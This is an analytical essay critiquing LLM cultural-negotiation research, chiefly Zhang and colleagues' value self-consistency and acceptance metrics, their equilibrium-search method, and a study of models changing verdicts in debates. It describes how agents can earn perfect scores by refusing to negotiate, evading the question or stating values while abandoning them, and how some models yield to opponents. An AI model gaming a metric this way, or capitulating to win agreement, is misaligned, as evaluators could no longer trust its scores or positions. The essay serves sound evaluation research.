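In Schwartz's theory the values form a circle, so the last row of the table is next to the first. Neighboring values, such as conformity and tradition, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

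Zhang and colleagues use the ten-value version, but their appendix omits security. This is probably a mistake in the write-up. If the labeling instructions also omitted security and it was always labeled neutral, every agent would automatically get a tenth of the maximum score.

### From two answers to one score

A labeler reads the agent's first answer and gives it one of three labels on each value: +1 if the answer is aligned with the value, −1 if it is contrary to it, and 0 if it is neutral. The labeler then does the same for the final answer, and

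value self-consistency = number of values with the same label both times / 10.

Zhang and colleagues average this over all topics.

Suppose the question is whether parents should control their children's upbringing. An agent begins, "Children should choose their own path, and girls should have the same choices as boys." The labeler gives +1 on self-direction, +1 on universalism and 0 on the other eight values. After the negotiation, the agent writes, "Parents should choose for their children, and girls don't need the same choices as boys." The labeler now gives −1 on both and 0 on the other eight. The agent has reversed every value it expressed, but eight of the ten labels match, so it scores 0.8.

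Most of that score comes from values the agent never mentioned. The formula counts two neutral labels as a match, so hedonism and power each add 0.1 to the score of an answer about parenting. The formula also gives all ten values the same weight on every topic. Self-direction is central to a dispute about upbringing and stimulation hardly matters, but a change in either lowers the score by 0.1.

The size of a change doesn't affect the score either. If the agent had only stopped mentioning self-direction and universalism, both labels would have gone from +1 to 0 and the score would still be 0.8. An agent that stopped mentioning three values would score 0.7, lower than the score of the agent that reversed two.

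The formula also ignores how close values are to each other on the circle. If an agent first defends a custom as tradition and later as good manners, tradition goes from +1 to 0 and conformity from 0 to +1. This agent also scores 0.8, even though it has moved only between neighboring values.

### Agreement by chance, and scores that correct for it

Some labels would match even if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. If each label had a one-third share and the labels on the two answers were independent, the expected match would be

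(1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3, or 33%.

Unequal shares raise this figure. With 60% neutral, 30% aligned and 10% contrary, it is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, or 46%.

If the label shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance level is about 67%. Zhang and colleagues report averages between 50% and 56% but don't publish the label shares, so the chance level could be well below those averages or above them.

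A chance-corrected score sets chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

corrected score = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match).

With a chance level of 46%, the agent that reversed two values scores (0.80 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 0.63. This is lower than 0.80 but still lenient, and the agent that only stopped mentioning those values gets the same score.

A distance-weighted score gives the two agents different results. It gives full credit for a match, half credit for a change of one step, and none for a change from +1 to −1. The chance level must be recalculated, because half credit raises the score expected by chance. If the middle label, 0, has a 60% share and the other two have 30% and 10%, two independent labels match 46% of the time and differ by one step 48% of the time, so the average credit is 0.46 + 0.24 = 0.70.

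| Score | Reverses both values | Goes quiet on both | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chance-corrected | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Distance-weighted | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Distance-weighted and chance-corrected | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Distance-weighted, without values that are neutral both times | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The method in the last row fits the example best, since an agent that has turned against every value it supported scores zero. But with only two values left to count, one mistaken label changes the score a great deal, and if both answers are neutral on every value, there is nothing to score. Evaluators can reduce the problem by adding up the credit over many topics before dividing.

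### Perfect scores for agents that don't negotiate

None of these corrections affects the right-hand column. As with any measure of consistency alone, an agent that repeats its opening answer gets a perfect score. The calculation uses only the agent's own two answers, so it doesn't reflect whether the other side made a reasonable offer.

An agent can also get a perfect original score by avoiding the question both times, because all ten labels are then neutral and all ten match. When Du and colleagues asked four small models for opinions, some answers did repeat the question without taking a position.

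A third way to get a perfect score is to keep stating a value while giving up what it was supposed to protect. Suppose agent A in the library dispute ends by writing, "Sunday is a precious tradition, and paid staff will open the library all day." A labeler could reasonably mark tradition as +1 in both answers, so A would keep its full score despite breaking its one firm condition, no paid Sunday work. The score measures stated values, and a different test is needed to check whether an agent's choices fit them.

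The opposite error is also possible, because a short answer has room for fewer values. An agent that mentions equality, free expression and accountability in a long opening answer may mention only one of them in a short final answer. The other two would go from +1 to 0 and lower the score, even if the agent's views had not changed. In the immigration case, the consultancy method's answers did become much shorter.

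### How accurately models label values

Zhang and colleagues call value self-consistency "model-based", which implies that a language model assigns the labels. Their June 2025 paper doesn't name that model or report how often its labels are right. The project website, where they say their code is available, describes the measure in one sentence and doesn't name the model either. The best available evidence on how accurate such labels are therefore comes from other studies of value labeling.

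*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes closest. GPT-4.1-mini first identifies which of Schwartz's values appear in a text, and GPT-4.1 then marks each one as +1, 0 or −1. Values that don't appear get a separate "irrelevant" label, so the scheme distinguishes not mentioning a value from discussing it neutrally, which isn't possible with Zhang's three labels. Two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.81. The models' agreement with human annotators, on 240 examples, was about 0.62, which is respectable but clearly lower than the agreement between the two humans.

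People agree less on other versions of the task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of the ten values in each. Two annotators picked the same value 62.4% of the time. Annotators agreed more often, 78.1% of the time, with a reference label that two language models had jointly chosen.

Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate how strongly 5,211 social media posts expressed each of 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's list. The average rank correlation between two people was only 0.201, even though all of them had passed a training exercise. The correlation between people and GPT-4o was 0.165, and it rose to 0.294 after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on posts where people mostly agreed.

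Epstein and colleagues point out that these correlations make agreement look lower than it is. If two people each see a single value in a post and pick different ones, their rank correlation is about −0.05, even though they gave the same rating to 17 of the 19 values. A share-of-matches score like Zhang's would be 89% for the same pair. For posts that express few values, rank correlation understates agreement and the share of matches overstates it.

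Two other results are more favorable to models. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a model's ratings of 4,503 posts with the average human rating. The model was typically off by 1.45 points, and a single person by 1.74. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), people approved 83.5% of a model's labels on 60 moral dilemmas. The second test is easier to pass because the raters saw the model's label and only had to say whether it was appropriate, so the first is stronger evidence that a model can predict how an average reader would label a text.

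However, an average reader may be the wrong standard in a study of cultural differences. Epstein and colleagues found that, for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. If language models have a similar tendency, a labeler with Western leanings could misread the Iraqi agent more often than the American one. Zhang's group itself argues that mainstream models lean Western, so it would be worth reporting the labeler's accuracy for each culture.

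The choice of labeler also changes the number of neutral labels. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) had two models look for Schwartz's values in the morals that people drew from stories. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of them, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. For morals written by language models, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%. Agents' answers may therefore get fewer neutral labels than human writing, but chance agreement could still differ considerably between labelers.

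Labeling mistakes can make a steady agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent expresses exactly the same values in two differently worded answers, and the labeler is right 80% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels. If the mistakes are independent, the labels on a value match with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66.

The agent should score 100% but scores 66%. If the labeler were 70% accurate, the agent would score about 54%. In practice, the labeler will often make the same mistake on similar answers, which would raise the score. A poor labeler therefore penalizes agents for rephrasing their views, while an agent that repeats itself word for word should avoid the penalty because the labeler will usually give identical text the same label.

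### How much stated values vary without a negotiation

If an agent's stated values vary between attempts, even a perfect labeler would find differences between two of its answers. Du and colleagues measured this variation in four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) by asking each question ten times.

One question set had 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way. The model rated how much it resembled each person on a six-point scale. The other set had 1,613 everyday dilemmas in which the model chose between two values and between two actions. Du and colleagues also asked for free-text opinions on both sets and had DeepSeek-R1 classify each opinion's stance.

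| Model | Portrait ratings that changed | Value choices that changed | Same free-text stance all ten times, portraits | Same free-text stance all ten times, dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 38% | 41.8% |

The first two columns count the questions on which a model changed its answer at least once. GLM4-9B changed its rating of every portrait at some point but never changed its choice between two values. The number of options seems to explain part of this difference. When the researchers expanded the dilemmas from two options to six, the share of GLM4-9B's value choices that changed rose from 0% to 56.7%. But Qwen2.5-7B's share fell slightly, so more options don't always make a model less stable.

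Value self-consistency scores free text, so Mistral-7B is the most relevant case. It gave each portrait the same rating all ten times, but when it wrote out its opinion, its stance stayed the same on only 10% of the portraits. Consistent ratings are therefore poor evidence that a model will express the same values in prose.

These figures can't be compared directly with Zhang's, because ten matching answers are much less likely than two. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of taking its usual stance each time and otherwise takes one other stance. The chance that all ten answers match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with about 90% for two answers. By the same reasoning, Mistral-7B's 10% on the portraits corresponds to about 67% for two answers. This conversion is rough because it treats every question as equally unstable.

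Some of the variation may also come from the classifier. Du and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 after it largely agreed with GPT-4o and Llama3-70B on a sample (kappa of about 0.85), but they report no check against human labels. They caution that their findings may not apply to larger models. Zhang's agents have 70 billion parameters and were trained extensively on one country's answers, so they could well be more consistent.

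Rewording a question can change a model's answers more than repeating it does. After small changes to the portrait prompts, Mistral-7B gave its usual rating only 20.5% of the time, though it had given the same rating every time with the original wording. Three students who answered both original and paraphrased questions were much less sensitive to wording, giving consistent answers on 95% of the portraits and about 91% of a sample of the dilemmas.

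An agent gives its first and final answers in response to different prompts. The final prompt may contain a transcript, a reminder to seek consensus and a new request. Setting the temperature to 0 would make repeated answers to the same prompt nearly identical, but it wouldn't prevent changes caused by the new prompt.

### A baseline without an opponent

Value self-consistency implicitly compares every agent with a score of 100%, as though an agent left alone would express the same values every time. A better comparison is the score the agent gets when it answers twice without negotiating. Researchers could measure it as follows:

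1. Ask the agent for its opening answer, as usual.
2. Leave out the opponent, and ask for a final answer with the same closing request and length limit as in the negotiation.
3. Label both answers with the same model and compute the share of matching labels.
4. Repeat this several times for every agent and topic.

The resulting repeat score reflects the agent's own variability, its sensitivity to the closing request and the labeler's mistakes. Only a difference between the repeat score and the negotiated score is evidence that the negotiation changed the agent's stated values. If an agent scores 70% alone and 56% after negotiating, the negotiation accounts for about 14 points. If it instead scores 57% alone, the negotiation made almost no difference, and it would be a mistake to attribute the agent's inconsistency to its opponent.

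In Zhang's consultancy method, each agent revises its answer without a real exchange, so the method resembles such a baseline. But each agent is also instructed to consider the other culture's requirements and look for a possible consensus, and these instructions alone may change its stated values.

Du and colleagues' experiment on persuasion shows why the comparison is useful. A second copy of each model argued against the first copy's choice. Llama-3-8B changed its decision in 91.9% of the dilemmas after one round of argument. When it answered the same dilemmas ten times with no opponent, it changed its choice of action at least once in only 29.3%. Ordinary variation can't explain so large a gap, but some of it could come from being asked to reconsider rather than from the argument. A control in which the second agent only writes "Please answer again" would separate these effects.

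Asking agents how sure they are doesn't seem to be a good substitute for repeating the questions, though it would take fewer queries. Du and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1, and the correlations between these ratings and how consistently the models answered ranged from −0.36 to 0.30.

Researchers can measure the chance level in a similar way by pairing an agent's final answer on one topic with its opening answer on another. This avoids having to assume label shares or treat the ten values as interchangeable. The two baselines then give the score a more meaningful scale:

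adjusted consistency = (negotiated score − mismatched score) / (repeat score − mismatched score).

Suppose the negotiated score is 56%, the mismatched score is 46% and the repeat score is 70%. The adjusted consistency is (56 − 46)/(70 − 46), or about 42%. An agent at 0% expresses values no closer to its opening answer than to an answer on another topic, and an agent at 100% has changed no more than it would have without an opponent. If the repeat score is barely above the mismatched score, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless, because the agent's stated values were too unstable, or the labels too unreliable, to measure the negotiation's effect on them.

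## What the cross-cultural experiment found and what its scores support

Perplexity-based acceptance and value self-consistency both come from one experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for agents from different cultures to settle a contentious question. Their own method scored highest on both measures. Its lead on acceptance is too large to be chance, but the scores conflict with the group's account of how the agents behaved, and the method chooses its text using measures closely related to these two.

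### The agents and the questions

The eight agents represent Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand, one country from each of eight clusters on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map places societies on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. In a negotiation, each agent speaks for its whole cluster, so a model trained on Iraqi survey answers argues on behalf of "African-Islamic" culture.

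Zhang and colleagues report that the agents capture the character of their countries, but one of their checks casts doubt on this. They gave the agents a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which should produce scores between 0 and 100. The Iraqi agent scored 97 for individualism and the American agent 50, although the American agent's prompt describes a culture with "individualistic values". On power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, the Danish agent scored −62. The American, Iraqi and Spanish agents all scored exactly 60 because their answers canceled out, leaving only the constant that the researchers added to every agent's score on that dimension. If the agents represent their countries poorly, the experiment can still compare ways of negotiating, but its results are little evidence about real cultures.

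The 457 questions come from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Human annotators and language models screened the survey items and rewrote the contentious ones as debate questions. The screening instructions give the example of whether the law should require adult children to support their elderly parents. Each question had to put at least two major cultures on opposing sides and involve values that people would not negotiate over. The two agents in a given pair may still agree on a question that divides other cultures. For example, Spain and Thailand may agree from the start on a question that divides Denmark from Iraq.

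Eight agents can form 28 pairs, but the group ran only seven because it had limited computing resources. Five of the seven include the American agent, the Iraqi agent or both.

### How the search for an equilibrium works

Two of the procedures, consultancy and debate, are baselines. In consultancy, each agent revises its answer once and is told to consider the other culture's needs without giving up its own core stances. In debate, both agents see the earlier arguments and write new ones at the same time, until each endorses the other's position or they run out of rounds.

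The group's own procedure adapts policy-space response oracles, a technique for games with too many strategies to list. A strategy here is a set of weights on written principles, which the paper calls guidelines. The search has five steps:

1. Each agent starts with a few principles from its culture, all with equal weight.
2. A program scores every pairing of one side's principles with the other's. It then looks for weights that form a Nash equilibrium.
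3. The program puts the weights into words, because language models tend to misread raw numbers, and each agent presents its position.
4. Each agent looks for weaknesses in the other side's position and drafts several new principles. The program picks the draft with the highest utility.
5. If that draft improves the agent's utility, it joins the agent's list and the search returns to step 2. The search ends when neither side adds anything.

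In the group's example about parents' control over their children, the English-speaking agent began with all its weight on "Respect Personal Autonomy" and the African-Islamic agent with all its weight on "Respect Family Decisions". The English-speaking agent then added "Prioritize Individual Rights Always", and the weight on its first principle fell to 0.75. The program reported that the agent's position "shows compromise and concession", although the new principle is, if anything, less compromising than the old one. The program had inferred a concession from the weights without accounting for what the principles meant.

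The weights may also be misleading. After finding an equilibrium, the program mixes the weights with an equal split to avoid extreme values. Suppose it mixes them half and half, and the equilibrium puts all the weight on one of two principles. That principle then gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the other gets 0.25, as in the example. With four principles, the same calculation gives one weight of 0.625 and three of 0.125, close to the English-speaking agent's final weights of 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 in the group's immigration case.

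Zhang and colleagues interpret those small weights as evidence that values such as human rights "remain present but secondary". But if the mixing is half and half, the equilibrium may have given these values no weight at all. This is an inference, because the African-Islamic agent's weights fit the pattern slightly less well (its largest are 0.73 and 0.61 in the two examples). Checking the released code could confirm or refute it.

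### What the utility rewards

The program scores a new principle as

utility = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty.

Consistency is the principle's cosine similarity to the agent's own opening. Acceptance is its cosine similarity to the other side's principles, with more weight given to those the other side currently emphasizes. Both are computed with Sentence-BERT, an encoder for whole sentences. Novelty is 1 minus the principle's similarity to the agent's closest earlier proposal.

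Suppose each side has one principle and the similarity between them is 0.4. The agent could then make any of these proposals:

| Proposal | Consistency | Acceptance | Novelty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat its own principle | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Propose something in between | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Copy the other side's principle | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 8.2 |

The intermediate proposal scores highest, as the group intended. Copying the other side comes a close second, and in a case like this it will always score higher than repeating the agent's own earlier proposal. Consistency and acceptance have equal weights, so an agent that copies gains as much on acceptance as it loses on consistency, and its higher novelty score puts it ahead. The main safeguard against an agent giving in completely is its prompt, which forbids it to violate its own values.

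Reaching an equilibrium is also weak evidence that the two sides have come closer, because an equilibrium exists for any two lists of principles, however opposed. The similarity between two principles is the same number for both agents. Some pair of principles has the highest total of that similarity, counted once, plus each side's consistency and novelty. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own principle in that pair, since any gain would raise the total further, so the pair is an equilibrium.

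Zhang and colleagues also varied the three weights and counted how many rounds the search took. It finished sooner with more weight on consistency and less on acceptance, which they describe as more efficient consensus. But the search ends when neither side has a better principle to add, so it can also end quickly because both sides refuse to compromise.

### The scores for each pair

The table groups the seven pairs by whether they include the American agent. All figures are percentages. The overall row is the plain average of all seven pairs, and each subtotal is the plain average of the pairs in its group.

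| Pair | Acceptance: consultancy | Acceptance: debate | Acceptance: search | Self-consistency: consultancy | Self-consistency: debate | Self-consistency: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. and China | 18.87 | 22.52 | 77.24 | 45.84 | 44.22 | 61.20 |
| U.S. and Iraq | 20.30 | 28.29 | 83.31 | 48.94 | 44.76 | 53.83 |
| U.S. and Thailand | 35.11 | 35.24 | 78.62 | 48.67 | 48.71 | 61.11 |
| *Average with U.S.* | 24.76 | 28.68 | 79.72 | 47.82 | 45.90 | 58.71 |
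| China and Iraq | 55.05 | 53.77 | 90.87 | 51.97 | 51.41 | 53.15 |
| Denmark and Iraq | 47.66 | 53.48 | 87.02 | 47.67 | 47.76 | 55.67 |
| Russia and Mexico | 49.35 | 48.11 | 84.49 | 53.50 | 56.27 | 56.38 |
| Spain and Thailand | 45.75 | 45.64 | 85.60 | 53.71 | 56.84 | 53.68 |
| *Average without U.S.* | 49.45 | 50.25 | 87.00 | 51.71 | 53.07 | 54.72 |
| **Overall** | 38.87 | 41.00 | 83.88 | 50.04 | 50.00 | 56.43 |

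The search has the highest acceptance score for every pair, by at least 33 percentage points. The table has no error bars, and the number of negotiations behind each row is unclear. The score of 90.87% for China and Iraq can't be a simple share of 457 questions, because 415 would give 90.81% and 416 would give 91.03%. Even with only 100 questions per pair, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the search's lead.

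The lead on value self-consistency is much smaller, at 6.4 points overall, or about 0.6 of the ten value dimensions. On average, an agent kept 5.6 of its ten labels under the search and 5.0 under either baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method maintains the agents' initial stances, which somewhat overstates the result, since an agent's labels changed on more than four of the ten dimensions on average. Some of that change may be unrelated to the negotiation, but the experiment has no repeat score to show how much.

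Most of this lead comes from the American agent's negotiations. Between the U.S. and China, the search kept about 1.5 more labels than consultancy and 1.7 more than debate. For the four pairs without the U.S., its average advantage was 0.3 of a dimension over consultancy and less than 0.2 over debate. Between Spain and Thailand, the search scored lowest of the three methods. Readers can't interpret differences this small without error bars.

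The American agent also accounts for the baselines' poor acceptance scores. Both baselines score below the chance level of 50% overall, but without the American agent they average 49.45% and 50.25%. In that agent's negotiations, the gap did not shrink on roughly three-quarters of the questions. Its views may be harder to reconcile with the others', its perplexities may be on a different scale, or its answers may change length more than other agents' do.

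### A method that selects for similar scores

The search picks each new principle partly for its similarity to what the other side wants and partly for its similarity to the agent's own opening. Perplexity-based acceptance and value self-consistency are meant to measure much the same two things. Consultancy and debate don't choose among drafts, so the search has the same kind of advantage as the best-of-50 method in Blair and Larson's experiment, which scored highest on the measure it used for selection.

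The advantage is less direct here, because the search selects with Sentence-BERT similarity while the evaluation uses perplexities and value labels. The results are therefore decent evidence that text chosen for one automatic score also does well on two others, but much weaker evidence that the equilibrium matters. A simple control would have each agent in consultancy write several revised answers and keep the one with the highest utility. If that closed most of the gap, selection would explain the advantage.

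### One question under all three procedures

The immigration case is about whether leaders should publicly criticize another country's policies. For this case, Zhang and colleagues publish the opening and final answers of the English-speaking and African-Islamic agents under each procedure.

| Procedure | English-speaking agent | African-Islamic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Starts with yes, ends with yes | Starts with no, ends with no |
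| Debate | Starts with yes, ends with yes | Starts with no, ends with yes, but "through diplomatic channels" |
| Search | Starts by supporting advocacy that respects sovereignty, ends with no | Starts with no, except for serious harm or rights violations, ends with no |

This fits the group's description of the baselines, in which consultancy leaves agents near their original positions and debate reaches "a high level of agreement" because non-Western agents drift toward Western values.

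The scores don't fit that description. Agents that hardly change their positions in consultancy should keep most of their value labels, yet their self-consistency is 50.04%, no better than in debate and lower than in the search. If debates usually end in agreement, the perplexity gap should usually shrink, but only 28.29% of debates between the American and Iraqi agents pass that test. Either the published case is unusual or the measures reflect something other than the agents' positions.

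Answer length is one possible explanation, since the perplexity gap may widen when answers get shorter. In debate, the English-speaking agent's answer shrinks from about 265 words to 55, and the African-Islamic agent's from about 125 to 60. Answers shrink even more in consultancy, while the search's answers are short from the start. The answers in the agents' training examples were two or three paragraphs long, so the baselines' long opening answers probably resemble that text more than their short final answers do, which would strengthen the effect. The English-speaking agent's answers shrink the most in both baselines, which would also fit the low acceptance scores for pairs with the U.S.

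Shorter final answers could also lower self-consistency, because they have room for fewer values. Short answers could therefore lower the baselines' scores on both measures, so the search's lead on both may not be two independent pieces of evidence.

This evidence comes from one published case, so length is only a possible explanation. The same case shows a more basic problem with the comparison, because each procedure starts from different answers. The search's opening answers are already fairly close, since both call for respecting sovereignty and protecting citizens, so its initial perplexity gap is not comparable with the baselines' initial gaps. This could work against the search as easily as for it, because a small gap leaves less room for improvement.

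The group could remove the problem by giving all three procedures the same opening answers, closing request and word limit. The initial gap would then be the same for all three, so only the final answers could affect the ranking.

The search's result is also an odd compromise, because it is more restrictive than either agent's opening position. The African-Islamic agent initially allowed public criticism of policies that seriously harm a leader's own citizens, and the English-speaking agent said leaders should advocate for their own citizens. Both agents ended by rejecting public criticism, and neither repeated the exception for harmful policies.

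### The 2026 version and its human studies

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a revised version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), in which they call the procedure Nash Consensus Negotiation. According to its abstract, they evaluated the procedure with quantitative metrics, qualitative analysis and "large-scale human studies", and found that it produced better and more balanced consensus than the baselines.

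The human studies matter because the 2025 comparison of the three procedures relied on automatic scores and the group's own reading of examples. The abstract bases its conclusion on the experiments as a whole and doesn't report the human ratings separately. It also doesn't mention perplexity-based acceptance or value self-consistency. It therefore shows that people took part in the evaluation, but not that their judgments agreed with either measure.

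ACL authors also fill in a form about their methods, the *Responsible NLP Checklist*. In theirs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that the paper includes the full instructions for participants and covers recruitment, payment, consent and ethics review. They also answer yes to a question about descriptive statistics, which gives error bars as an example.

Both versions also use the negotiations as training data. In 2025, the group trained agents to prefer the more agreeable answers from the negotiations to their initial ones, then placed them on the Inglehart-Welzel map again and found that they had moved closer together. This is useful evidence because the map uses ten survey questions and no perplexities, so the convergence extends beyond the scores the negotiation produced. Zhang and colleagues report in their 2026 abstract that training on negotiation data reduced cultural distances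 by up to 95.53% across several kinds of model, which is the best case and not the typical one.

In the 2025 results, both agents moved toward the traditional end of the map's traditional-secular axis. As in the immigration case, the two sides became more alike partly by moving in the same direction, rather than simply meeting in the middle.

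## Telling mutual compromise from one side giving way

Suppose two agents start at 0 and 10 on some scale. If they both finish at 5, each has moved five points. If they both finish at 9, the first has moved nine points and the second has moved one. The distance between them falls from 10 to 0 in both cases, so a measure of closeness gives the two outcomes the same score. Evaluators have to compare each agent's final position with its opening position to find out who gave way.

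### Each side's share of the movement

Call the agent that starts lower A and the other B. An agent's concession is how far it moved toward the other's opening position:

A's concession = A's final position − A's opening position

B's concession = B's opening position − B's final position

A's share of the movement = A's concession / (A's concession + B's concession).

| Outcome | A moves | B moves | A's concession | B's concession | A's share |
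|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway | 0 to 5 | 10 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| A does most of the moving | 0 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Both move up | 0 to 12 | 10 to 12 | 12 | −2 | 120% |
| They swap | 0 to 10 | 10 to 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A negative concession means an agent moved away from its opponent. In the third row, A adopted B's view and B became more extreme. The last row has an even split but no agreement, so the share is informative only alongside the final distance. If the concessions add up to zero, the share is undefined, and evaluators can report the two concessions instead.

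An even share also doesn't prove that a deal is fair, because the share depends on where the agents chose to start. An agent that exaggerates its opening demands will look generous. If A opens at −10 instead of 0 and still settles at 5, its share of the concessions rises from 50% to 75%, although the deal is the same.

Free text has no ready-made scale. People or an LLM judge can place each statement on a scale written for the question, such as "never" to "always". Evaluators can also use embeddings and measure how far a final text lies along the line between the two opening texts:

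position = (F − A)·(B − A) / ‖B − A‖².

Here A, B and F are the vectors for the two openings and the final text, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. A position of 0 is level with A's opening, and 1 is level with B's. This measure keeps the direction of movement, but it can still miss a reversal in meaning because embeddings can place a sentence close to its negation.

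### The fairness plot and the drift toward the West

Zhang and colleagues plot the outcomes of negotiations between their American and Thai agents to show which side moved. Each point is the outcome for one topic, placed by its distance from the American agent's opening position on the horizontal axis and from the Thai agent's on the vertical axis. A dashed diagonal marks equal distance from both. Outcomes from their equilibrium search lie near the diagonal, those from consultancy stay near the opening positions, and those from debate lie toward the American side. They conclude that debate pulls agents toward "WEIRD" values, those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

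The plot uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most and keeps only the first few. PCA makes it possible to draw hundreds of dimensions on a page, but it can distort distances. Suppose each text had three coordinates, with the American opening at (0, 0, 0), the Thai opening at (6, 0, 8) and the outcome at (3, 0, 8). The outcome is 3 from the Thai opening and about 8.5 from the American one. If the projection drops the third coordinate, the outcome appears to be 3 from each and falls on the diagonal.

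The description of the plot does not include how much of the variation the two dimensions keep. It is also unclear how PCA produced axes that indicate distance from two chosen texts, since its axes normally follow the directions of greatest variation. Evaluators could use the full vectors to calculate both distances and plot them without PCA.

Even exact distances would leave two problems. First, a text can be equally far from both openings without being between them. If the openings are 10 apart, a text that is 13 from each still sits on the diagonal, so a vague or irrelevant statement could look like a fair compromise. Second, each negotiation ends with two statements, one from each agent, but the plot shows only one point per topic. If that point were an average, two agents that never changed their positions would be plotted at the midpoint and appear to have compromised perfectly.

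The plot therefore suggests that debate outcomes resembled the American agent's text more than the Thai agent's. It can't establish that the Thai agent adopted Western values, because the resemblance could come from wording, and a single pair can't show whether debates favor Western positions or one agent just changes its position less. Pairs such as China and Iraq would provide a better test, because if both agents drifted toward American positions, neither could be copying a Western opponent.

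The group explains this by saying that fine-tuning leaves in place the habits a model learned from mostly Western training data. This is plausible. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's civic and moral judgments with national surveys and found the closest match in WEIRD countries. The model was answering alone, so the result supports a Western starting bias but not the claim that debate brings it out. In their 2026 abstract, Zhang and colleagues still credit their method with reducing assimilation toward WEIRD values, but they give no separate figure for how far each side moved.

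### The same kind of switch under two names

Zhang and colleagues' reading of the immigration case shows how much depends on the interpreter. In debate, the African-Islamic agent switched from no to a qualified yes on public criticism, which Zhang and colleagues call "implicit value hegemony rather than true intercultural compromise". Under their own method, the English-speaking agent moved to no, and they describe the result as common ground.

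A rough scale makes the two outcomes comparable. Let 0 mean that leaders should never criticize publicly and 10 mean that they should do so whenever their citizens are affected. One reasonable placement of the published statements is this:

| Procedure | English-speaking agent | African-Islamic agent | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 10 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Equilibrium search | 6 to 0 | 3 to 0 | 6 and −3 |

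On these numbers, the African-Islamic agent made 75% of the movement in the debate, while the English-speaking agent made all the concessions in the search. Other readers might choose different numbers, especially for the English-speaking agent's opening in the search, which doesn't mention public criticism directly. But if they give that opening any number higher than the African-Islamic agent's, the search outcome is still at least as one-sided as the debate.

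The group could defend the different labels by arguing that the two agents moved for different reasons. If the underlying model leans Western, the African-Islamic agent may have drifted back to the model's default views, while the English-speaking agent must have moved for another reason. Evaluators could check this by asking the African-Islamic agent the question over the same number of turns with no opponent. If it still drifts toward "yes", that would support the group's explanation. Evaluators could also remove the cultural labels, show people each agent's first and last statements, and ask which agent gave way.

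### Who changed their verdict in 1,000 dilemmas

Changes in position are easier to track when agents choose from a fixed list. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. The models could blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

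GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash first debated in pairs under a synchronous format. Each model gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and responded again, for up to four rounds. The prompt told them to prioritize getting the verdict right and not to change it merely to reach consensus.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed by the end | Changed first verdict, all dilemmas | Changed first verdict, when they disagreed |
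|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 90.6% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 87.1% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 82.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

The last column divides the published rates by the share of dilemmas on which the models initially disagreed, since a pair that agreed at once had no reason to continue. The three agreement rates are fairly similar, but the pairs differed in how evenly the two models changed position. Gemini made almost 99% of the changes in its debates with GPT, while Claude and Gemini split theirs almost equally.

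Even an equal split of changes is limited evidence of compromise, because two agents can swap verdicts and still disagree. Given their rates of change, Claude and Gemini must both have changed their verdicts in at least 43% of their disagreements, and some of those cases may be swaps, like the one in the last row of the first table. Sachdeva and van Nuenen observed swaps when they revised the prompt to give consensus more weight. With the revised prompt, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, but final agreement rose by only 3.2 points with Claude and 10.1 with Gemini.

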